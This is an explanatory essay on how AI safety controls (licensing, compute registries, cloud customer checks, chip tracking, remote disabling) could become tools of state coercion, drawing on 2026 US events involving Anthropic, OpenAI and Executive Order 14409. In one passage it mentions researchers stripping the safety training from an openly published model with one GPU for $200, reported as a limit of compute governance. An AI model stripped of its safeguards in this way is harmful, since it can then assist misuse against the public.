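# How AI safety controls could become tools of state coercion

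## The tools, and how a government could turn them

AI safety controls are the laws, records and technical devices that governments use to try to stop people from building or using powerful artificial intelligence in dangerous ways. Most of them concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. Some controls are in force, such as export controls, which restrict sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Others are still bills or rough engineering designs. Supporters of AI safety controls worry that a frontier model could help someone design a pathogen or break into critical computer networks, and that nobody could repair harm on that scale.

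Any such control gives officials knowledge about AI developers and some power over them. Officials can use both for the purpose that justified the control. They can also repurpose them, which means using them for a different end, such as favouring a friendly company, punishing a critical one or getting hold of a model for themselves. In 2026 the United States government used existing security powers to issue an order against the models of one developer, Anthropic. A government's leverage over an AI developer depends first on what the developer needs and who supplies it.

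### What frontier AI depends on

A frontier AI developer needs advanced chips, data centres to house them, and legal permission to sell its models. If it doesn't own the chips and data centres, it also needs a cloud company willing to rent them out. The usual term for computing power is "compute", which is measured in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

Only a few companies supply advanced AI chips and the equipment and memory they require. Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Gizmodo reports that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that do this. It also reports that all rivals of the American chip designer Nvidia together hold 10% of the market for AI graphics processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces over 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks*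 (2026). The chips also need fast memory, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, counts three major suppliers of it, all effectively sold out.

Ownership of the finished machines is only slightly less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about a quarter, most of it on chips of its own design. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. These estimates draw on company filings, analysts' figures and studies of data centres, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the imbalance is far larger than the error.

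Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to roughly 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic roughly 1.2 million. Both of these leading developers rent nearly all of that hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A government that wanted to stop Anthropic from training a model could therefore largely rely on orders to Google and Amazon, its main providers. Google's own AI laboratory depends less on outside providers, so the government would have to confront the parent company directly.

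Developers also depend on governments for permission to sell, because they can earn money from a model only where they may legally offer it. A government that buys AI for its own offices can exclude developers it dislikes from those contracts.

### Why compute is the handle

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware. They argue that compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) mostly lack.

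Compute is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place. The chips draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of households, and the building that houses them needs permits and a grid connection. Satellite pictures can show the building but not what runs inside it, so somebody at the data centre has to report that.

Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. A published algorithm or a leaked model file can't be controlled this way, because anyone can easily copy it.

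Computing power is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips, and engineers can state their speed and memory in standard units. A regulator can therefore set a numerical threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor has since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much computing power cost at least $100 million at the time.

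The fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, strengthens the other three because a regulator who wants to find, count or withhold chips has to deal with only a handful of companies. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since the ultraviolet machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

None of these properties depends on the regulator's motives. An official can find a political opponent's data centre as easily as a reckless developer's, and can withhold chips from either just as easily.

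Compute controls most constrain the largest developers, who cannot hide, and barely affect someone running a stolen or published model on modest equipment. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's openly published Llama 2 Chat with one graphics processor and $200. They also expect algorithmic progress to keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability. So the controls cannot reach part of the danger that justifies them, though they easily reach the established companies that a government might want to pressure.

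### What the five tools are for

Five tools recur in the proposals:

- Licensing forbids developers to train or release a model without official permission, so that someone outside the company examines a dangerous model before it can do harm.
- A compute registry is an official record of who holds or uses large amounts of AI computing power, from which a regulator can tell who is in a position to build a frontier model.
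- Cloud customer checks, or know-your-customer (KYC) rules, oblige a cloud company to establish who is renting its machines, so that a dangerous buyer cannot work behind an anonymous account.
- Chip tracking, through sales records or signals from the chip itself, shows whether exported chips stayed in the places for which the exporter had permission.
- Remote disabling stops a chip or a model from a distance, by a stop order or by withholding permission to continue, when waiting for a court or an inspector would take too long.

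These tools are at very different stages of development. Cloud companies already know a good deal about their large customers, but Sastry and colleagues call enforcement built into the hardware highly speculative and say its robustness is unproven.

### Panopticons and chokepoints

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) offer a theory of how governments use systems like this. They argue that economic networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state with power over a hub can gather information through it or deny others access to it.

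Their main example is SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. In the 1970s banks used telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. A New York bank built its own system, and competitors who feared depending on it set up SWIFT as a cooperative near Brussels. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it. SWIFT's founders wanted cheaper transactions, but they also unintentionally created a single organisation that the United States and its allies could compel to hand over information and cut off other states.

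Farrell and Newman call the first of these the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one or a few people can observe everyone else. A state with physical access to a hub, or legal authority over it, learns what passes through, and its targets can do little to prevent this because the hub is so hard to avoid. The second is the chokepoint effect, in which the state limits or penalises use of the hub, harming those who lose access because they have no good substitute.

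In their account, a state can exploit either effect only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and institutions that let it give the necessary orders. The second requirement explains why the United States had the panopticon but not the chokepoint on the internet. It could oblige companies to supply information but had no institutions for demanding that they shut other countries out.

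Farrell and Newman were writing about states that coerce foreigners. They studied finance and the internet and offered only anecdotal evidence for supply chains, so applying their theory to a government and its own AI companies takes some care. The chip factories are in Taiwan and the ultraviolet machines come from the Netherlands, so Washington needs other governments' cooperation to control those stages. But Nvidia, the big cloud companies and the leading Western developers are mostly American, and the United States clearly has jurisdiction over them. The theory's second requirement is suitable domestic institutions, so whether an American government can watch or cut off an American developer depends almost entirely on what domestic law allows and domestic institutions will tolerate. Farrell and Newman observe that such institutions change slowly, partly because people at home fear that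 new capacities will be turned against them too. Laws that create AI safety controls supply the missing institutions, though the reasons for those laws may be good.

### Four routes from protection to coercion

A government can get from protecting the public to coercing a developer by watching, denying, conditioning or seizing.

A government that monitors AI development learns who is building what. Before the First World War, trade, finance and insurance all ran through London, so British planners could see where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them, according to the historian Harold James, whom Farrell and Newman quote. A compute registry could do something similar for AI. If an official read there that a company which had refused defence work was about to rent 100,000 chips for six months, the official would know roughly what the company was planning and when an interruption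 would hurt it most. Regulators might also ask for some details that developers share with only a select group of their own employees.

Denying means cutting someone off from computing power. Sastry and colleagues describe one design in which advanced chips carry a digital licence that a regulator must renew. The regulator could slow or stop a data centre by letting the licence lapse. Ordering a cloud company to cut off a customer would have much the same effect and require no new technology. When suppliers have sold out years of production, a developer who loses one provider cannot just move to another.

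Conditioning means giving permission in return for something. Good regulation often does this. For example, a cloud company might have to see a safety audit before it rents out capacity for a very large deployment, a condition that addresses the risk. In June 2018 the Financial Times reported, in a story that Farrell and Newman cite, that the president of the company EN+ was stepping down to help win a waiver from American sanctions. That may be a fair condition if the sanctions are about who runs the company. Conditioning becomes coercion, in the sense meant here, when the concession has nothing to do with the danger, as when an official withholds a model licence until the developer drops a lawsuit or hires a favoured contractor. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, centres his definition on this kind of leverage, a bargaining advantage that an actor draws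 from its position in a network. This route to coercion is also the hardest to prove, because a threat that works leaves no order for a judge to review. Where developers dare not refuse a formally voluntary arrangement, the result is de facto licensing that no legislature has voted for.

Seizing means taking over the models or the chips. A trained model is a file, and running a single copy takes far less hardware than training it did. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it might take a few dozen chips. A government that obtained the file could use the model without the developer's consent or staff. A government can also take control without physically taking equipment. Farrell and Newman give an example from the 1990s, when the internet pioneer Jon Postel planned a global institution to run the internet's addressing system. American officials threatened him with criminal sanctions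 and gave the job to a private body in California, under a contract that left the government an implicit veto. The closest proposal in AI is a single international laboratory for frontier development, a "CERN for AI". Sastry and colleagues discuss it with some sympathy but say that, in the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government could monopolise the technology.

### Three cases that are easy to confuse

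Some of what developers and opposition parties call abuse is not abuse, and people arguing about these tools often conflate different things.

A government can use a power lawfully and for its stated purpose and still face serious objections. Critics of American limits on chip exports to China, for example, say the limits block harmless research along with the dangerous kind and push China to build a supply chain free of American influence. These objections are to the policy itself, and do not show that anyone has misused the power.

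Using a power for something other than its purpose is a separate problem. For example, a legislature might create a registry to find hidden training runs, and officials might then use it to choose which companies to audit for tax. A loosely worded statute might even make this legal. Evidence of such misuse includes a demand that doesn't match the danger officials name, or a rule that applies to one company but not to its equally risky rivals. Motives are often mixed, and an official can have both a real security concern and a grudge.

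The most serious case is a government using a control to escape elections, courts or legislatures. Shortly before a vote, it might cut off the AI services that opposition parties and newspapers rely on. It might also reserve the strongest models for a small group that answers to no one, a danger studied in research on AI-enabled coups.

The remedy depends on how a government uses the tools. Voters and legislators can change a lawful policy they dislike. Courts and inspectors can catch a power being used outside its purpose, provided they see the records. Those remedies are the first to fail against a government that is already evading courts and legislatures. It then helps if control of the tools was divided from the start, so that nobody had all of it.

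### A warning from the advocates

Sastry and colleagues themselves acknowledge that compute governance can serve widely shared goals like safety, but can also infringe civil liberties, prop up the powerful and "entrench authoritarian regimes". They list threats to personal privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, economic costs, and the centralisation of power. On centralisation, they mention companies that capture their regulator, and the long record of centralised governments suppressing dissent and making poor economic decisions. They also warn that the controls may fail because of better algorithms, small specialised models with dangerous abilities, and evasion.

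In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by four of the paper's nineteen authors, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues are blunter. They foresee more opportunities for corrupt or power-seeking officials and conclude that "some things are better ungoverned". They disclose that several co-authors worked at OpenAI and call suspicion on that account healthy. That tie could bias them for or against regulation, since a large developer may welcome rules that burden smaller rivals but dislike a regulator that controls its supply of compute. Their general warning rests on the history of concentrated power, not on any documented abuse of compute controls, in a field they describe as in its infancy.

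They recommend five guardrails:

1. Leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing out of the controls. By their estimate AI data-centre chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.
2. Use methods that protect privacy, ideally ones that tell the regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules.
3. Keep compute controls for risks that justify prevention in advance, such as catastrophes for which nobody could pay afterwards.
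4. Review the thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
5. Write substantive and procedural safeguards into the controls, by statute where possible. The law would limit which controls are available, what information regulators may request and whom the rules cover; it would also provide for public comment on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, judicial review and public reports.

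The first guardrail protects ordinary people well but does not protect frontier developers, because the controls still apply to them. The second would limit how much a government can watch, if the technology can be made to work. The third and fourth narrow the circumstances in which a control can be used, but the same officials still decide whether to use it. Only the fifth restrains a government from denying compute or attaching conditions to it, and it depends on the government still obeying judges and inspectors. A government that wants to seize a model may not need a compute control to do it.

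## Licensing and government review before a model is released

Of the five tools, a licence gives officials the most direct power over a developer, because the developer earns nothing from a new model until the government approves its release. American senators and researchers proposed such licences in 2023. In 2026 the Trump administration said it was not requiring licences, but critics on the left and right say it created a requirement anyway through informal pressure.

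### Where a licence gives officials discretion

A complete licensing regime has seven steps: a threshold, an application, testing, a decision, conditions, revocation and appeal. Nobody can describe in advance exactly what a dangerous model will look like, so every step needs some human judgement, which a dishonest official can exploit.

The threshold determines which models need permission. A threshold based on the computing power used in training is crude, but developers can apply it themselves. One based on what a model can do matches the danger better but gives officials much more discretion, because the result depends on which tasks their testers choose and how hard they push the model to perform them. If the threshold is also secret, an official could set it to cover a critic's newest model and narrowly exclude an ally's without either company knowing. Security regulation doesn't require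 secret thresholds. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export rules have for decades included public figures, such as bit lengths for encryption, so that companies could tell what their obligations were while officials kept their methods of assessment classified.

A developer above the threshold has to apply for a license, which means handing over information. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies in the current American review may face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the model. An official who wants to hurt a company can keep requesting documents, and each request will look reasonable by itself. The completed file would also interest the company's competitors,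 or a government that wanted the model for itself. Even if the officials are honest, hackers may target the federal systems that hold these files.

Testing requires judgment, even though it seems like the most objective step. Testers may well find that a frontier model completes some dangerous tasks some of the time and that its safeguards stop most attempts at misuse. Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A tester under political pressure could favor a government ally by testing its model with the safeguards on and a critic's model with them off, even if both reports were accurate.

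The official can then approve the model, refuse it, or delay the decision. Delay best suits an official with a bad motive, because it requires no reasons and a few weeks matter a great deal when rivals keep releasing stronger models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a scenario in which a president holds back one company's model while a competitor in which his family has invested releases its own. A legislature can guard against delay by setting a deadline after which a model is approved automatically, but an understaffed agency might then let a dangerous model through.

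Approval usually comes with conditions, and many would be sensible. A regulator might ask the developer to watch for customers who write malicious software, or to release the model first to organisations that can fix the weaknesses it finds. But because a language model produces text, an official could also ask the developer to change the model's answers about an election or a war, and could do so by telephone. The libertarian Cato Institute thinks the risk of retaliation is particularly high for products that can create expressive content. The Center for American Progress says secret demands about content are easy to imagine, partly because President Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". Neither think tank reports a case in which officials made a model's release depend on how it answered political questions.

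In March 2026, the Trump administration called on Congress to let Americans seek redress when an agency tries to dictate the information an AI platform provides, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). The article called this ironic because, in its view, the administration had just tried to compel certain outputs from Anthropic.

An official who can revoke a licence has leverage over the developer for as long as the model is on sale. Revoking a licence also harms the developer more than refusing one, because customers have by then built products on the model. Revocation may be justified, since outsiders often find ways around a model's safeguards only after its release. But most models have such weaknesses, so an official can choose which developer's weaknesses to treat as serious.

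A developer who loses at any of these points may be able to appeal. An appeal restrains officials only if judges have written reasons, a rule to compare them with, and access to the evidence, some of which may be classified. Even then, delay favors the officials, because a frontier model may be out of date before the court rules. A company with another model awaiting review also has a reason not to sue the officials who will decide on it.

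### The proposals of 2023

Licensing had influential supporters in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In September, the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for legislation. Under it, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

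The senators' framework relied mainly on conflict-of-interest rules and the licensing body's independence to prevent abuse. Conflict-of-interest rules stop an examiner from owning shares in an applicant, but they do little to protect the examiner from informal pressure by the White House. The framework was also too brief to settle thresholds, time limits or appeals, which largely determine how easily an official could misuse a licence.

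In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues argued that government needs some way to act before a model causes harm. They reasoned that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and that models spread quickly once somebody has published or stolen them. If a harmful model can spread before anyone notices the harm, punishing its developer afterwards comes too late. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to regulators, and some means of making developers comply. The strongest means they considered was licensing, which they thought potentially excessive for the models of the day but perhaps justified later for activities with a real chance of large-scale harm. They acknowledged that regulation could slow innovation or fall under the influence of the companies it covered.

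Congress passed no licensing law, and President Biden's notification rule did not oblige developers to wait for permission.

### Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration opposed such rules when it took office. Its attitude shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of the order is about defending computer systems, and section 3 deals with new models.

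Under that section, the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is over the threshold. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer who joins can ask whether a model is over the threshold, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government.

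Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. Breaking Defense (2026) mistakenly describes the 30 days as coming before publication. An unsigned draft had provided for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, so developers gained something from the final wording.

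Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has the final word on which models meet the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the order's classified tests with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public. Breaking Defense adds that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, which is true in the sense that the NSA can judge a model to be covered whether or not its developer cooperates. However, the order gives the agency no power to demand a copy of the model before release and attaches no penalty to the designation.

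Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. On paper, the arrangement has a threshold, something like an application, and tests, but no approval that an official could withhold. The disclaimer gives developers limited protection, however, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including those over exports. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in such orders, nobody can sue the government under the order itself, so a developer who felt forced into the review would need to rely on another law.

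The government used one of those other powers on 12 June, ten days after the signing, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company then shut the models down.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview instead of opening it to everyone as planned. The Center for American Progress quotes the company as saying that it did so at the government's request, with a small group of partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". The preview went to 20 partners through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, according to Mail.ru's *Politico рассказало о тоске по Байдену в техногигантах США*, a Russian summary of reporting by Politico and Bloomberg. Altman called the change bad news and said OpenAI was working with officials towards general availability. He told employees that the government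 was increasingly worried about the most advanced models, and that OpenAI had to work with it on safety even where the company disagreed. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

It is less clear how far officials chose the partners. OpenAI's statement shows only that the government knew who they were. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the latest models. That would amount to customer-by-customer approval, though the two people were describing future releases, not GPT-5.6 in particular. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' AI releases, which leaves open whether officials decide who may use a model before its release.

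Developers were staging releases before the government asked them to. Anthropic had already limited Mythos to a handful of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. In June the government took over part of the decision about who got access first and when everyone else could follow. Its request was what one would expect from officials worried about hacking, and the Center for American Progress, though critical, doesn't allege that they wanted anything else in return. The episode is good evidence that a release had come to depend on official permission, but not that officials used the permission to favour an ally or change what a model says.

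### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House on 4 August. The officials told the firms that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

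The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays some details leaked to Axios. Officials would review only closed models, whose developers keep the model file private, and would exempt open-source models. During the review, the models would stay in secure environments, and the developer's own employees would have limited use of them for 30 days. If that limit is reported correctly, the review would delay the launch, and the company's engineers may also lose a month of work with their best model. The exemption, if it is also reported correctly, would leave out models that nobody can recall once they are public, although many of those are less capable than the best closed ones.

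Secrecy harms security as well as fairness. A company that hasn't seen the rules can't prepare for them, and people in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know too little about. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview and that a coalition of left and right wants the text published. Officials have respectable reasons to keep the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to pass a known test and a foreign government could learn from the tests what the NSA fears, but these reasons don't apply to time limits or routes of appeal. De Mooy suggests that officials keep the detailed tests classified and publish a simpler screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know when to expect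 a review.

The text was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. By then the administration had moved on to a second arrangement with the industry.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It commits each company to four layers of control: the company monitors its own models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the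 company fixes any faults. Officials do not appoint the auditor or set a common test (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

The four-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders is much harder for a government to abuse than a licence, because officials make no decisions under it. That also makes it weaker against a reckless developer, since the company picks its own auditor and nobody can fine it for ignoring the result. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording in which the signatories allowed that it might make sense to turn them into law later.

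CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced deadlines for these promises after a meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the same day.

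The officials at that meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in early October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a defence under-secretary and the head of the government's personnel office, and its members include the defence secretary and the vice president, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. If that period began on 4 October, the report is due in early February 2027. Two Democratic members of Congress have criticised the Force, one because Congress has not authorised it and the other because it may be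 a public-relations exercise.

At its first meeting, the Force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Clayton has talked more about reporting than about requiring permission to release a model. He wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force is considering a legal duty for developers to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such a duty would give officials a good deal of information about developers but no power to block a release.

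Clayton's example also shows that officials already instruct companies informally. He said that when Anthropic's AI agents submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, the government immediately told the company to help those affected repair their systems. That instruction was appropriate to the harm, but a company is unlikely to ask which statute authorizes an instruction when it comes from the director of national intelligence.

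### Is participation voluntary?

The administration's answer relies on the wording of section 3(c) and on its officials' denials. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston presented the order as common-sense collaboration with industry. Early access also has a strong security justification. A model that is good at finding flaws in widely used software helps both attackers and defenders, and defenders need time to write fixes and install them in banks, hospitals and power stations. Giving only defenders the model for a few weeks could prevent a great deal of damage. The Congressional Research Service likewise expects that the review could reveal vulnerabilities and potential abuses earlier.

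The critics mostly accept that the government may need this power, but they object to how officials use it. De Mooy calls security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress grants that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did, because every developer who might refuse now faces an implicit threat. Cato calls the result a "licensing system in disguise" and expects companies that decline the tests to face retaliation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described it to Semafor as a de facto licensing regime behind closed doors.

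None of these critics is neutral. The Center opposes this president on most things, Cato dislikes almost any form of pre-approval, and the unnamed executives who complained to Politico have a commercial interest in faster releases. One of those executives compared the arrangement to European licensing, and Politico reported that companies were afraid to ask the White House for clarity in case it responded with export controls. Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, said that the government had brought new releases almost to a halt. That was an exaggeration, since GPT-5.6 reportedly received clearance within two weeks. Still, the criticism is more credible because a progressive think tank and a libertarian one described the arrangement in the same way despite their different politics.

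The best evidence for the charge of de facto licensing is that OpenAI postponed a planned launch at the government's request and then worked with the government towards general availability. The charge is weakest on motive. The Center is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI very probably did, but it may also have shared the government's worries or wanted to protect its defence contracts. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what happened in June and July 2026. While the framework remains secret, it is harder to say whether the term describes a lasting system.

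### A formal licence and an informal one

Cato argues that an informal licence can be worse than the formal kind, which it has always opposed. It criticises the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines in the United States, and believes that political motives can prompt extra reviews there. But a statute sets out what the FDA may do, and the agency has to decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. Cato complains that when AI models are reviewed, nobody outside knows why a model was judged too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Developers can't appeal against the government's requests, and journalists can't compare them because they aren't written down.

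The difference between a formal licence and an informal arrangement matters at each of the seven steps. An official who favours an ally under a formal licence leaves two files that a court or an inspector can compare. Under an informal arrangement, the official can ask the ally for nothing, so there is no second file to compare. The Center gives the example of an administration that accepts the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election but not its Democratic counterpart. Nobody has reported this happening, but without published criteria for partners, the public could not find out if it did.

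Formal licensing also has dangers. It gives officials a power to block releases that they would otherwise have to improvise. Every later president inherits that power, including any with worse intentions than the people who created it. Licensing can cover every developer in the country, whereas informal pressure works best on a few large companies with government contracts and much to lose. Licensing paperwork and fees burden small firms most. Informal pressure is also easier to end, because a developer willing to accept the consequences can refuse and see whether the threat is real, and a new administration can drop the practice in a day.

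A licence with public thresholds, deadlines and written reasons is probably the less dangerous of the two where courts are independent and officials obey them, because abuse leaves evidence that somebody can act on. If officials ignore the courts, most of that advantage disappears, and they can use the licence to shut a company down while appearing to act lawfully. Both think tanks want Congress to replace the present arrangement with a statute. The Center would include a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review, while Cato would limit any regime to significant risks. Neither statute would do much good if it left in place the broad security powers behind the present pressure, since an official who disliked a licensing decision could still use them.

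## Existing security powers turned on an AI developer

The informal pressure of mid-2026 worked partly because developers had seen the government use harsher powers against one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In February and March of that year, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a disagreement over contract terms. In June, an export control order took its two newest models off the market for 18 days. Congress had written the laws behind these actions for other purposes, such as keeping sabotaged equipment out of military systems and sensitive technology out of foreign hands.

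### The disagreement over use limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what went wrong. The two sides mostly did not dispute the history it sets out.

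Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a human decision. In autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put such a clause into all the department's contracts for AI services.

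Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. It also worried that someone would have to interpret a phrase like "mass surveillance", perhaps in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in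 a particular operation, although Amodei had told the department before the blacklisting that the company had no objection to that use.

### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would officially designate it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems, and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

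Congress passed that Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that factories would fill military orders first. Its best-known power lets the president require a company to accept a government order and put it ahead of other customers' orders. President Biden had relied on the Act for an AI safety control, his rule on reporting large training runs, before Hegseth proposed using it to remove a developer's own safety limits.

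A priority order for tanks or ventilators mainly changes who gets them first. The Pentagon already had Claude, so an order would have concerned the terms of use. The government could have demanded the same model under a contract without the two prohibitions. That would probably have been enough, because Lin found that the limits on the military version were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. A more intrusive order would have required Anthropic to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests. Anthropic would then have had to make a product it did not sell, and it is much less clear that a power to put government orders first extends that far.

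Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since using the Act would imply that Anthropic is essential to national security and the designation would imply that it is a danger. The threats made more sense as bargaining tactics. A company that rejects a customer's terms normally loses the contract, and Amodei had accepted that outcome. Hegseth's threats went further: he would either damage Anthropic's business with other customers or take the product on his own terms.

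### Two posts, then the paperwork

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but that agencies that relied on it heavily, such as the Pentagon, would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time.

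A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Read literally, the ban covered Anthropic's main cloud providers, Amazon and Google, which also sell to the military, so enforcing it could have cut the company off from its chips. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on doing business with Anthropic and did not defend it in court.

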